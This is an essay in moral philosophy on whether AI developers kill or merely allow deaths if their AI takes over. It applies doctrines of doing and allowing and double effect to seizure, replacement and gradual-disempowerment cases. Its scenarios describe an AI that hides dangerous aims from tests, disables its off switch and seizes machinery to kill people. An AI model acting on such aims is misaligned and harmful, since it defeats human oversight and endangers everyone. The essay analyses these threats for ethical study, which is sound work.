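# Do AI developers kill or merely allow deaths if their AI takes over? Doing and allowing, double effect, and responsibility for an independent agent

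## What is the question, and what turns on the answer?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, by killing people or by taking away their power to decide. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, some researchers consider even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first. The moral question is conditional, so we can examine it without settling that disagreement. If people build an AI that later kills or disempowers humanity against their wishes, have they killed, enabled a killing, or merely failed to prevent one?

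The question concerns the conduct of the AI's developers, meaning the companies and individuals who design, train, test and release it, together with whoever directs them. Moral philosophers have written a lot about killing and letting die, but their stock examples involve boulders, trolleys and drowning children. Unlike a boulder, an AI might have aims, and the developers made it.

### Three cases

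The standard example is the seizure case. A company gathers a vast amount of text, images and other data and trains a model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Staff then refine the model by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they do not, alternating training with testing until the results meet their specification. They connect the model to software that lets it plan, use tools and act with little supervision. The company then releases the model, hoping it is safe, and continues to monitor it. These are the usual stages of AI development, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them.

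During training, though, the model has acquired aims that nobody chose. Developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviour training will produce, and researchers have seen small examples of this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but the answers were not right more often. In the seizure case, the model's unchosen aims are dangerous, and the tests miss them, perhaps because the model can tell a test from real use. Customers give the system access to servers, money and machinery, the AI takes control, and most people die.

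Here, saying that the AI "decides" to kill means only that it selects a course of action that no human selected for it. This doesn't require the AI to be conscious. Whether a decision in this minimal sense can reduce the developers' responsibility is a separate question.

In the story, the company's staff act when they train the model and omit something when they fail to run a test. Releasing the model looks more like opening a gate. If they notice the trouble afterwards, it also matters whether they try to switch the system off. The question "Did they kill?" may therefore have no single answer for the whole sequence.

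The case has two variants, which differ mainly in who, if anyone, intends the deaths. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imaginary futures in which AI kills almost everyone according to whether the intent to kill lies with a state, an institution, a few individuals, the AI itself or nobody. In the seizure case, it lies with the AI.

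In the replacement case the developers want AI to take humanity's place, and some people do want this. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The article reports that when a former member of Congress said there that AI should remain a tool, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him that most people in the room disagreed. According to the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection, reported in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Google co-founder Larry Page argued in 2015 that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Someone could want a successor without wanting anyone dead, since they might hope for a slow and voluntary handover. The moral problem is most serious when the developers' plan requires people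 to be removed.

In the drift case, many firms and states hand functions to AI, each for its own reasons, until humans have lost control without any AI attacking. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve human interests tolerably well partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines do the work more cheaply, that need disappears, and competitors displace any firm or state that holds out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also argues that managers hand over authority because refusing would put them at an immediate economic disadvantage, not because anyone sets out to surrender it. Humans end up disempowered, meaning that they survive but permanently lose effective control over their collective future. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, since people need land, energy and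 food that the new economy may put to other uses. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a version in which solar panels pay better than crops and most of the remaining humans starve.

People can disagree about how bad disempowerment would be without the deaths. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count a loss of autonomy, where people can no longer make meaningful choices, as one way humanity could fail to survive. They do not say the same of a world where AI holds political power but leaves people much freedom in their private lives.

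### Two distinctions that cross

Many people's first reaction to the seizure case is that the developers did not mean it. Another common reaction is that the AI did the killing and the developers only failed to stop it. These two defences rest on different distinctions.

The defence that they only failed to stop it rests on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, illustrates the distinction with a man called Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital at once. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could block it with his car but would then reach hospital too late, so he drives on and the boulder kills Victor. In the other version, a stationary boulder blocks Bob's way. He pushes it, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor. The stakes for each man are the same in both versions, yet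 most people think that Bob may drive past the rolling boulder but may not push the stationary one. This judgement reflects the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. Philosophers have long disagreed about what counts as doing harm.

If developers say they did not mean to cause the deaths, their defence rests on the distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the usual example of two bomber pilots. One aims at civilians because their deaths will weaken the enemy's resolve. The other aims at a military target, such as a weapons factory, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Even if the number of deaths and their certainty are equal, many people think that only the attack on the factory could be permissible. The doctrine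 of double effect is an attempt to explain when and why such an attack is permissible.

It is easy to run the two together, and the encyclopedia warns against it. Both pilots kill. When Bob pushes the boulder he kills Victor too, though Victor's death is of no use to him and he would be glad to see the boulder miss. Conversely, someone may stand by while a child drowns in order to inherit the child's fortune, which is an intentional letting die. All four combinations occur:

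| | The agent intends the death | The agent does not intend the death |
|---|---|---|
| **Doing harm** | The pilot who aims at civilians | The pilot who aims at the factory; Bob pushing the boulder |
| **Allowing harm** | The heir who lets the child drown | Bob driving past the rolling boulder |

The seizure case belongs in the right-hand column because the developers hoped that nobody would die, but that doesn't tell us which row it belongs in. In the replacement case, the developers may train and release exactly the same system in exactly the same way, but want the result. The column then changes and the row stays the same. So even if the developers never meant anyone to die, that doesn't show that they didn't kill.

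### What the classification decides

An act is permissible when morality does not forbid it, given the agent's options and the reasons for and against each. A constraint morally forbids treating someone in a certain way even when doing so would bring about more good overall. Most people who accept constraints accept one against killing, so it matters whether developers whose AI takes over kill people or merely allow them to die.

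Whether developers would be killing or merely allowing deaths affects how strong their justification has to be. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, her survey of the debate, Woollard imagines a mountain rescuer driving two injured people to hospital. On the way the rescuer sees a third person, Charlie, in the path of a boulder. If the rescuer stops to free him, the two passengers will die, so it seems clearly permissible to drive on. But if the boulder blocks the road and the only way through is to push it onto Charlie, saving the two passengers is no longer reason enough, even though one person dies and two are saved in both versions. If building an AI that seizes power is a way of killing, then the medicines and wealth that developers hope for have to meet the far stricter standard that applies to pushing the boulder.

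Whether someone kills or merely allows a death also affects how much they must give up to avoid it. A person may let a child drown if the rescue would kill the rescuer, but may not push the child into the pond to save themselves. Blair uses this example in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* to explain the doctrine. Companies make a similar argument when they say that holding a product back would ruin them. Ruin may be a respectable excuse for not rescuing people from somebody else's AI, but it is a poor excuse for killing them.

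The answer could also affect whether the dead were wronged or only unlucky. Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn, two of the main defenders of the doctrine, base it on rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on doing and allowing, they hold that negative rights, which are rights against interference, are stronger than positive rights, which are rights to aid. Quinn argues that if others may injure or kill a person whenever they stand to gain more than he loses, he has no real say over his body, and it belongs in effect to the community. On this view, Victor has a complaint against Bob when Bob pushes the boulder but not when Bob drives past to save his own life. Allowing harm can also wrong someone, as when parents let their children starve, but only if the victim had a right to help. People killed by an AI would therefore have a stronger and simpler complaint against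 its developers if the developers had killed them rather than allowed them to die.

### What it leaves open

Blame is a judgement about the agent, and it depends on motive, knowledge and what the agent had reason to expect. How much blame an agent deserves does not settle whether the act was permissible. The best-known attack on the doctrine of doing and allowing came from the philosopher James Rachels in 1975. He described two men who would each inherit if a young cousin died. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes in meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Defenders of the doctrine reply that he overlooks the difference between blame and permissibility.

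Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the doctrine by restating what it claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he took it to be about how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. In his example, the police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. In the same way, an unjustified letting die can be as bad as an unjustified killing. Jones had no justification, so he does not meet even the lower standard for letting die.

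The reply seems right as an answer to every kind of me-too defence, and it is directly relevant to developers. Suppose they only allowed the deaths.

Developers who merely allowed deaths could still deserve as much blame as many killers if they ignored good evidence of danger to make money. Careful developers who killed through an error that nobody could have foreseen might deserve very little blame.

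A moral conclusion that the developers killed people would not settle which crime, if any, they had committed, because criminal law commonly separates murder from manslaughter by the killer's state of mind.

Using force against the developers would be harder still to justify, and showing that they are doing harm would not be enough. Thomson (1976), in *Self Defense and Rights*, examines the view that an attacker simply forfeits the right not to be killed and finds it unsatisfactory. Vallentyne, in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, considers people who wrongly harm others while justifiably believing that they act permissibly, as some developers might. He allows defensive force against them only if it suitably reduces the harm, and how much force is allowable depends on how far the person is responsible for that harm. Violence against an engineer whose colleagues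 and competitors would carry on the work fails the first condition.

The classification may still affect what others are permitted to impose on a developer. In a reply to Rachels reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm asks whether it would be permissible to kill each of the two men if that would bring the boy back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. In her example, though, killing the man would revive the victim, and no attack on a developer could do that.

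### The consequentialist challenge

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is, or is likely to be, compared with the alternatives. For them, doing harm is no worse in itself than allowing it, and many also say that intending harm is no worse in itself than foreseeing it. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, McMahan (1993) raises the objection with a case in which one must either kill one person to save two or let the two die: can the way one acts on a single occasion matter more than the whole of the extra life that is lost? Jonathan Bennett, a critic of the distinction, argued that "I could have prevented it, but I did not" is nothing like having had no part in the matter. To such critics, caring about the distinction can look like a wish to keep one's hands clean while people die.

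Samuel Scheffler's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also summarises, starts from the practice of holding people responsible. Holding oneself to any moral requirement means regulating one's own conduct, and that already gives what one does a special place among all the things one could affect. The argument supports drawing some distinction of this kind but doesn't show exactly where to draw it.

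Giving up the distinction would also have troubling implications. Woollard points out in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* that either killing becomes much easier to justify than people ordinarily believe, so that one might kill to protect a personal project, or letting die becomes much harder to justify, so that everyone owes far greater sacrifices to strangers in need. Some consequentialists accept the more demanding result.

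Consequentialists and people who believe in a right not to be killed will usually agree about a reckless company, since risking everyone's life for a small gain is bad on any view. They disagree about a company that believes, on decent evidence, that its AI will prevent more deaths than it can be expected to cause. For a consequentialist, that belief, if correct, largely settles whether the company may release the system. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to be killed must first know whether releasing it would count as killing them if things go wrong. If it would, the people at risk may have a valid objection even if the release is expected to prevent more deaths than it causes.

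*Correction: in "What it leaves open", the sentence beginning "The reply seems right to me-too defences" is garbled. It should read: "Quinn's reply bears directly on developers."*

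## Is building the AI a way of killing or a way of letting people die?

Philosophers have offered several tests for telling doing harm from allowing it, most of them designed for cases involving simple objects such as boulders and bullets. It helps to begin with a version of the seizure case in which the AI is only a mechanism, as much like a boulder as possible. It has dangerous aims only in the sense that a badly built boiler tends to explode, and nothing it does counts as its own decision. The company trains it, tests it and releases it, and most people die. If the company merely allows the deaths even here, there is little need to ask about the AI's decisions. If the company does harm here, then the developers' main argument that they merely allow deaths in other versions of the case will have to be that the AI makes its own decisions.

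### Starting a fatal sequence

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot doubts that the everyday words "kill" and "let die" capture the distinction that matters morally. Having someone killed is not strictly killing him, yet it seems just as bad. Turning off a respirator might count as killing, yet it can seem no different from allowing a death. She prefers to ask who is the agent of the harm. A coroner who finds that someone died of poisoning identifies a sequence of events that led to the death. Whoever started that sequence is the agent of the death, and so is anyone who kept it going when it would otherwise have stopped.

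Foot counts two other relations to a fatal sequence as ways of allowing harm. A person forbears to prevent a harm when they could step into a sequence already under way but don't. A person enables a harm by removing an obstacle that is "holding back a train of events" (Foot's phrase, quoted in Woollard's *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, 2008).

In the seizure case, people die because machines kill them or cut off what they live on. The machines do so because the AI directs them, and the AI can direct them because the company trained and released it. Before the training, no such sequence threatened anyone. On Foot's test, the company therefore initiates the sequence and does harm rather than allowing it.

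It is less clear whether releasing the model, considered separately from building it, counts as killing or allowing. A company that lifts the restrictions on a finished model resembles someone removing an obstacle, which Foot considers a way of allowing. But she has in mind a danger that "did not start by our agency", and this danger did start with the company if it trained the model. A company that unlocked someone else's model could more plausibly say it had only enabled the harm.

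One of Foot's examples is close to the developers' situation. She thinks nobody may knowingly expose a person to deadly fumes while making a substance that would save many lives, even if the poisoning is only a side effect. Developers who only risk deaths know less than this manufacturer, but if the deaths come, the developers will also have started the sequence that led to them. Foot also thinks it wrong to put out a deadly fire by causing a flood, even if the flood would kill fewer people. If a flood is already on its way, though, she thinks we may steer it to where it will drown fewer people. A company that points to the diseases its AI might cure is proposing to create a new danger in order to fight an existing one, as in the case of causing the flood.

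Woollard argues in her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that Foot's account is promising but unfinished. Quinn had objected to it with the case of a man who usually lights his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man lets his neighbour die, but it would be odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before he left. Woollard replies that the sequence leading to the harm must be suitably independent of the agent, regardless of when it begins. Foot never explains what makes a sequence independent. This omission makes borderline cases hard to settle, but it matters little for an AI takeover, because the harmful sequence consists of the company's own product at work and so is not independent of the company in any obvious sense.

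### Action, movement and difference

On Quinn's test, an agent does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one contribution is more direct than a second if the second explains the harm only by explaining the first. The mountain rescuer acts by driving past Charlie, but the driving explains Charlie's death only because it explains why nobody freed him. The rescuer's most direct contribution is therefore the failure to free Charlie, which makes this a case of allowing harm.

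Quinn's test is useful for AI development, which mixes acts with omissions. Suppose the company skipped an evaluation that would have exposed the model's aims. Skipping it explains the deaths only because it explains why the company went ahead with the release. So the release is the more direct contribution to the deaths, and it is an action. On Quinn's account, the company therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it only failed to evaluate the model.

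Bennett complained that Quinn never explains what makes a piece of behaviour an action, or why pushing a boulder isn't just a failure to leave it where it is. *Morality and Consequences* (Bennett 1980) contains a measure that fills this gap. A vehicle stands on a slope above a cliff, and John pushes it over. In a second story, the vehicle is already rolling and John kicks away a rock that would have stopped it. In a third, he could put a rock in its path but does not. Bennett pictures all the ways John could have moved his body at the time as points in a square, M. H is the part of M that ends with the vehicle over the cliff. When John pushes the vehicle or kicks the rock away, H is a tiny share of M. When he doesn't put a rock in the vehicle's path, H is nearly all of M. Bennett calls John's part in the wreck positive if H is a small share of M and negative if it is a large one. He uses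 bodily movements because space and time give an objective way to compare how specific two movements are.

The staff could have spent the months of training in countless ways, almost none of which would have produced this model. Releasing it also took fairly specific movements. Both steps therefore count as positive in Bennett's sense. It makes no difference whether release is more like pushing or opening a gate, because Bennett counts both John's push and his kick as positive.

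A company could try to avoid this by automating the last step. If its systems will publish the model at midnight unless someone cancels, then at one minute to midnight nearly everything the staff could do ends in release, so letting midnight pass is negative on Bennett's test. But someone had to set the timer, and that was positive. The test applies to what people do at a particular time, so the staff's later inaction doesn't change how it classifies setting the timer.

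The best-known objection starts from one of Bennett's own cases. Henry is in a sealed room full of fine metallic dust. If he keeps perfectly still, the dust will settle, close an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Nearly any movement would save Bill, so keeping still counts as positive on Bennett's account, although most people would say that Henry merely lets Bill die. Quinn adds a room with a motion detector, where any movement sets off the bomb. Waving an arm there counts as negative, although it looks like killing. Our moral judgements also match how the cases look rather than how Bennett classifies them. It seems that Henry may keep still in the dusty room if that is the only way to save five other people, but may not wave his arm in the other room to save five.

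According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bennett replies that our intuitions mislead us here. Keeping still is nearly always one of many ways of not bringing something about, so we take it for allowing even when someone has rigged the room. He imagines a man who finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. She will be able to breathe if he moves at all, but he stays still and she suffocates, which does look like killing. This reply is somewhat persuasive for the dusty room, but much less so for the motion detector, since it is hard to think of setting off a bomb with one's arm as letting anything happen. The dispute makes little difference for developers, because nobody trains a large model by keeping still, and the model would not exist if they had done nothing in particular.

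On a simpler test, an agent does harm rather than allowing it if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. Shelly Kagan examines such tests to discredit the distinction between doing and allowing. By this test the company does harm, because without it there would have been no such AI. But the test gives the wrong result in other cases. Suppose a king's younger son squanders his inheritance and starves when his elder brother, the new king, refuses him food. The test implies that the elder brother does harm, since without him the younger would have had the throne and plenty to eat, but he only lets his brother starve.

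In Alan Donagan's version, we consider what would have happened if the agent had been unable to act at the time, for instance because he was asleep. If the developers had all slept through the months of training, there would again be no such AI. But counterfactual tests like this go wrong when something else would have caused the same harm. An assassin who shoots his victim has killed him even if a colleague across the street would otherwise have fired. Woollard concludes in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that the tests wrongly assume that whoever does harm must make the difference to whether it occurs. If a rival would have released an equally deadly model, a counterfactual test may imply that the company did not kill anyone, but that is a reason to distrust the test.

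### A chain that reaches the victim

Woollard tries to complete Foot's theory. She calls a fact substantial if it is suited to be a link in a harmful sequence, such as the fact that a boulder is rolling down a hill. Other facts, such as the absence of a wall at the bottom, are normally background conditions. On her view, an agent does harm when an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from the agent's behaviour to the victim, and merely allows harm when the behaviour matters only through a background condition.

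Suppose that Bob's car is parked in the boulder's path and would stop it, but he drives it away to get to hospital. His behaviour matters "only" through the car's absence, because driving off would have made no difference to Victor if the boulder had been too big for the car to stop. Bob therefore merely allows the harm. But if the car belongs to Victor, Woollard thinks that Bob does harm, because Victor has lost protection that was his own and its absence counts as part of the sequence leading to the harm.

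In the seizure case, the staff run the training, the model acquires its aims, the company deploys it, the model takes over machinery, and the machinery kills people. Each of these facts is positive, meaning that it concerns something that happened rather than something that failed to happen, and positive facts are substantial. So if the AI is treated as a mechanism, the developers do harm rather than merely allow it.

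The developers might try to break the chain by redescribing the release. They could say that the software confining the model belonged to them, just as the car in the boulder's path belonged to Bob, and that they only moved it out of the way.

Guns pose a similar and serious problem for Woollard's theory. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that in most guns, pulling the trigger only disconnects a catch, called the sear, that holds back a coiled spring. Suppose Bob shoots Victor with a gun he owns, sear included. Bob has apparently only stopped his own sear from protecting Victor, so the theory seems to imply that he merely allows the death. Woollard replies that the sear is more than a barrier, because without it the spring would have no pressure and there would be no threat. She amends the theory so that removing one's own barrier counts as doing harm when the barrier is part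 of what does the harm.

Unlike a sear, the software that confines an AI may contribute nothing to the danger it holds back, so the amendment, taken literally, might not cover it. But Woollard's reason for the amendment still applies. Requiring people to keep their own property from attacking others does not put that property at the others' service, whereas requiring Bob to park his car in front of a stray boulder would. The developers' behaviour also matters apart from the confining software, because their training made the model dangerous.

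An AI might disable its own off switch on the way to taking control. Blair raises the same difficulty with a landslide. Someone pushes a car with a person in it down a slope, the car sets off a landslide, and the landslide sweeps away a rock that would have stopped the car. This is plainly still a killing, even though a barrier was removed partway through the chain. Woollard's answer, as Blair reports it, is that the death would still have depended on the push if somebody else had moved the rock. In the same way, the deaths would still have depended on the AI's release if the off switch had already been broken.

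Blair objects that by this reasoning, a man who stabs someone to death would appear merely to allow the death. A stabbing kills by stopping the flow of blood, and if the blood had stopped for some other reason, the stabbing would have made no difference. Woollard's rule about belongings seems to answer this objection, because the blood belongs to the victim, just as the car belongs to Victor.

### What the victims lose

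According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm finds two essential features in letting someone die. The victim loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help at that time, and saving him would mean interfering with the agent. Some killings may also have these features, and Kamm thinks they are morally equivalent to letting die.

The seizure case has neither feature for most of its victims. They were alive before the company existed and needed nothing from it to stay alive. Sparing them also doesn't impose on the company for their sake. In an example that Woollard discusses, Kamm compares two drivers who each swerve into a tree, one to avoid running over a pedestrian and the other to rescue someone from a different danger. Both may suffer the same harm, but the first driver accepts it to avoid imposing on the pedestrian in the first place. A company that loses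 money by cancelling a dangerous release is like the first driver.

There could be exceptions. Suppose some patients survive only because the company's AI makes a drug for them each day. If the takeover merely stops the supply, they lose only what they would have had through the company's help, so on Kamm's view their deaths are morally closer to letting die. The same may be true if the AI kills them in some other way, though not of their neighbours who don't need the drug. This result is odd, and it would matter more if nearly everyone depended on AI.

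### Where the AI's decision comes in

The mechanical version counts as killing under each of the tests, for much the same reason. People were in no danger of this kind until the company made something dangerous, and the danger then reached them. Under Foot's test, the company's conduct started the sequence. Under Bennett's, it took specific movements to produce that sequence, and under Kamm's, the victims lost what they already had.

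If the AI does decide for itself, it does so after the release, when it is running on customers' machines and selects a plan to take control and kill people. By then the developers have made and released a dangerous system, but they did not choose what happens next and would have stopped it if they could.

Someone who accepts Foot's test might argue that the fatal sequence begins with the AI's decision, and that the developers only supplied the agent that kills. Woollard explicitly allows for this argument, since on her account we don't typically say that a person has done harm if the sequence "ran wholly through another's independent will". She leaves open what this condition requires and whether it matters morally. So on both theories, the verdict that developers do harm is provisional.

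Quinn's test is different because it ranks only the developers' own contributions to the harm, and releasing the model is still the most direct of those. The counterfactual test also gives the same result as before, because the victims would have lived if the company had never existed. So does Kamm's, because the victims lose lives that they had without the company's help. On these theories, even if the AI did the killing, that is not by itself a reason to think that the developers merely allowed it.

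Bennett distinguishes what the word "killing" covers from what he thinks matters morally. He says someone can be positively instrumental in a death without killing if another agent intervenes, if the result depends on a string of coincidences, or if the act raises the risk of death only a little, say from zero to 10 per cent. He thinks an intervening agent makes no moral difference, since nobody would accept the plea "I merely hired someone to kill her". But that example does not settle the seizure case, because a person who hires a killer wants the death and arranges for it, while developers who hope that their AI is safe do neither.

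Perhaps the choice between a mechanism and an independent agent is too simple. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard considers who does harm when a driverless car hits someone. If an ordinary car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to swerve, we still treat the driver as doing harm, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body. She uses this case against Quinn, who thought that people do harm through an object when they control it and intend what it does. The frightened driver doesn't intend the car to hit the pedestrian. And someone who could stop a log from rolling into an enemy, but gladly lets it roll, has control and intention but merely allows the harm.

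Nobody is related to a driverless car quite as a driver is to an ordinary car. Woollard thinks that existing concepts may not settle who counts as doing what the car does, and that people may need to agree on conventions. They might treat an owner or manufacturer as doing what the car does, or treat the car itself as an agent for this purpose. But she rules out the view that no constraint against doing harm applies. A driverless car might be taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. If it stops, the passenger will die, and if it drives on, it will crush the pedestrian. It must stop, just as a human driver must, and the simplest explanation is that the pedestrian has the same protection against driverless cars as against human drivers.

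The argument also applies to an AI that seizes power, at least as far as the victims are concerned. They keep their claim against being killed even when the killer is a machine. But it doesn't follow that the developers violate that claim.

### Does the distinction matter?

Rachels thought that the distinction between killing and letting die had no moral importance in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his cousin, and Jones watches his own cousin drown. His argument depends on the assumptions that the two men differ only in that one kills and the other lets die, that they behave equally badly, and that what holds for this pair holds in general.

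Each assumption has its critics. Kamm denies that the men are on a par, since she would allow killing Smith, but not Jones, to revive the boy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection from Scott Hill, who denies that the cases match. Jones finds the boy drowning and can choose between killing him and letting him die, whereas Smith never has the option of merely letting him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds the boy drowning and chooses to kill him. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than either of the others, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

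Kagan attacks the inference, even though he is also sceptical of the distinction. To generalise from one pair of cases to all killing and letting die, Rachels has to assume that moral factors add up, so that if killing by itself makes an act worse in any case, it must do so in every case. But in other pairs, matched just as carefully, the killing seems far worse, as when Bob pushes the boulder rather than driving past it. The same reasoning applied to that pair would prove that killing is worse in itself. The two arguments cannot both be sound, so something is wrong with the way they generalise. Moral factors may not always combine by addition. If they sometimes multiply, a factor could make a large difference in one case and none in another.

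Foot explains why the bathroom case might be special. Adults owe children care, and nothing excuses Jones from giving it, so he violates a duty to help that applies in full. Smith violates a duty not to interfere. The two violations can be equally bad but different in kind. If helping one person meant abandoning five, the duty to help would give way, but the duty not to kill would remain.

Bennett rejects this sort of explanation. He holds that a basic moral reason has the same force everywhere, so if the distinction ever matters in itself, it must always matter. He argues from his own analysis, on which doing harm just means that few of the agent's possible movements would have led to it. He doesn't see how that could make the agent more to blame. He doesn't rely on cases like Rachels's, because he thinks that when "the seas of wickedness are running so high" nobody can detect a small moral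 difference.

We think otherwise, he suggests, because avoiding a small region of the square is usually easier than staying inside one, just as it is easier to stay out of Liechtenstein than to stay within it. On this view, we should ask how much the developers would have had to give up to avoid building the AI. Bennett accepts a consequence that many people will find hard to believe: if a threat to my career excuses me for not bringing someone a benefit, it should, other things being equal, excuse me for actively preventing them from getting it. A company that would be ruined by holding back its AI would then have as good an excuse for killing people as for failing to save them.

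Those who think the distinction does matter usually appeal to rights. Foot connects her sequences with negative rights, which are rights against interference. Someone who interferes breaks into an existing sequence and starts a new one, and so becomes the agent of the resulting harm. Quinn argued that without strong negative rights, people would have no real say over their own bodies.

The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder finds this argument incomplete because it doesn't explain why negative rights, rather than some other set of rights, should take priority. If rights over the upper half of the body took priority instead, people would still have a say over something.

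Woollard answers that nothing really belongs to a person without protection from two kinds of imposition. In causal imposition, someone's behaviour changes what is mine against my wishes. In normative imposition, someone's needs oblige me to use what is mine for them. In Woollard's example, a laptop isn't really mine if others may use it whenever they want, or if I must type out strangers' work whenever that would help them more than it would harm me. A constraint against doing harm protects people from causal imposition, and a permission to allow harm protects them from normative imposition. This is why the line falls between doing and allowing and not somewhere else on the list of possible rights.

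Her account also explains why the developers' freedom to use their own property is a weak defence. A rule against releasing a deadly AI does not force them to put their chips or engineers to work for anyone else, and it leaves them free to do almost anything else with what they have. The victims of a takeover, by contrast, are harmed in their own bodies, which belong to them more clearly than anything else does. A consequentialist can reject the premise that our bodies belong to us in this strong sense, but must then accept that each person's body is available for whatever use would do the most good.

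### Disempowerment without deaths

Foot's reasons also apply if an AI takes away people's power to decide but leaves them alive, to the extent that the takeover works by interference. She counts property among the things that negative rights protect, and an AI that seizes factories, bank accounts and weapons interferes with sequences of events that were already under way. Developers who start that process are agents of the loss, just as they would be agents of the deaths if the AI killed people.

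Quinn's rationale applies to disempowerment only by analogy, because it concerns a person's say over what happens to his own body, and an AI might govern without touching anyone. Still, he thought that something is ours only if our say over it can override the greater needs of others. If an AI may overrule people whenever it could run their common affairs better, then those affairs are not theirs in this sense, much as a person's body would not be his own if he had no negative rights.

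Woollard's rationale needs an extra premise to count humanity's loss of control over its future as an imposition. Her argument is strongest for bodies and minds, weaker for other possessions, and gives nobody authority over what doesn't belong to them. Taking over someone's house or savings is an imposition in her sense. But humanity's collective future doesn't belong to any one person, and humanity could lose control of it while each person's body and possessions were left alone. The extra premise is that people jointly have a claim to control their institutions, somewhat like the claim each person has to his own body. Many people believe this, but it is a claim in political philosophy that the doctrine of doing and allowing doesn't establish.

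The drift case is harder for all of these theories. Foot admits that it is sometimes impossible to pick out a single fatal sequence, and recalls a lawyers' example about a man who sets off into the desert. One enemy has bored a hole in his water barrel and another has filled it with brine. The drift case involves thousands of firms and governments instead of two enemies, and none of them means anyone harm.

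Many of their steps also look like withdrawals of help. When a firm replaces its workers with AI, it stops paying for labour it no longer needs. The workers lose wages and influence they had only through the firm's cooperation, which is the first of the features Kamm finds in letting die. But people hold votes and legal rights whether or not anyone needs their work, so a government that used AI to take those away would be interfering.

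Even the deaths at the end of such a process are hard to classify, as in the future where people starve because solar panels pay better than crops. On Woollard's test, taking food or land from its owners counts as doing harm. But in one of her examples, a man learns that his accountant is about to give a tenth of his income to a starving village, and stops the payment. She thinks he merely allows the villagers to die, because the money is his. If the landowners acquired the farmland fairly and simply stop growing food on it, they are in the same position. So whether the landowners kill the people who starve depends on whom the land belonged to. Woollard means belonging in a moral sense, not a legal one, so a valid deed of sale would not settle the question.

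## Does the AI's own decision to kill break the link to its developers?

If the AI in the seizure case is only a mechanism, its developers do harm rather than merely allow it, on nearly every test philosophers have proposed. But unlike a boulder, the AI plans how to take control, changes the plan when something gets in the way, and chooses killing as part of it. No human chooses any of this, so the developers can argue that the killing was done by an intervening agent, meaning someone or something whose own decision comes between a first person's act and the harm.

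### Why a later choice might cut off an earlier one

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. If someone starts a fire in a forest and a breeze spreads it, we trace the damage back to the person who started the fire. But if a stranger pours petrol on the flames, and the forest would otherwise have survived, we trace the damage back only to the stranger. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general principle that a voluntary act, or a coincidence, limits what we count as the consequences of an earlier act, even if the later events would not have happened without it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (du Bois-Pedain 2021) quotes a formula for which later acts have this effect. The second person's intervention must be "free, deliberate, and informed", and the two people must not be acting together.

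Honoré's *Causation in the law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that such a "break" is not a gap in the physical course of events, since the petrol only matters because there is already a fire. But when we want to explain an outcome, we look for something abnormal or for a deliberate act aimed at bringing it about, and we rarely look further back once we find one. Hart and Honoré apply the same habit to responsibility. Honoré's reason is that people need some limit on what counts as their own doing. A student who passes an exam needed parents, teachers, a doctor and whoever paid the grant. If they all had an equal share in the success, it would not be especially the student's.

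Critics reply that the best explanation of an outcome need not identify who should answer for it. This seems right about AI. "The AI was trying to take control" might be the best explanation of why people died, but the developers might still have to answer for building something that would try. Honoré's exam example doesn't help the developers much either. If an AI finds a cure for a disease, its developers will expect some of the credit, and most people would give it to them. It is hard to see why the AI's decisions should break the developers' link to its killings but not to its discoveries.

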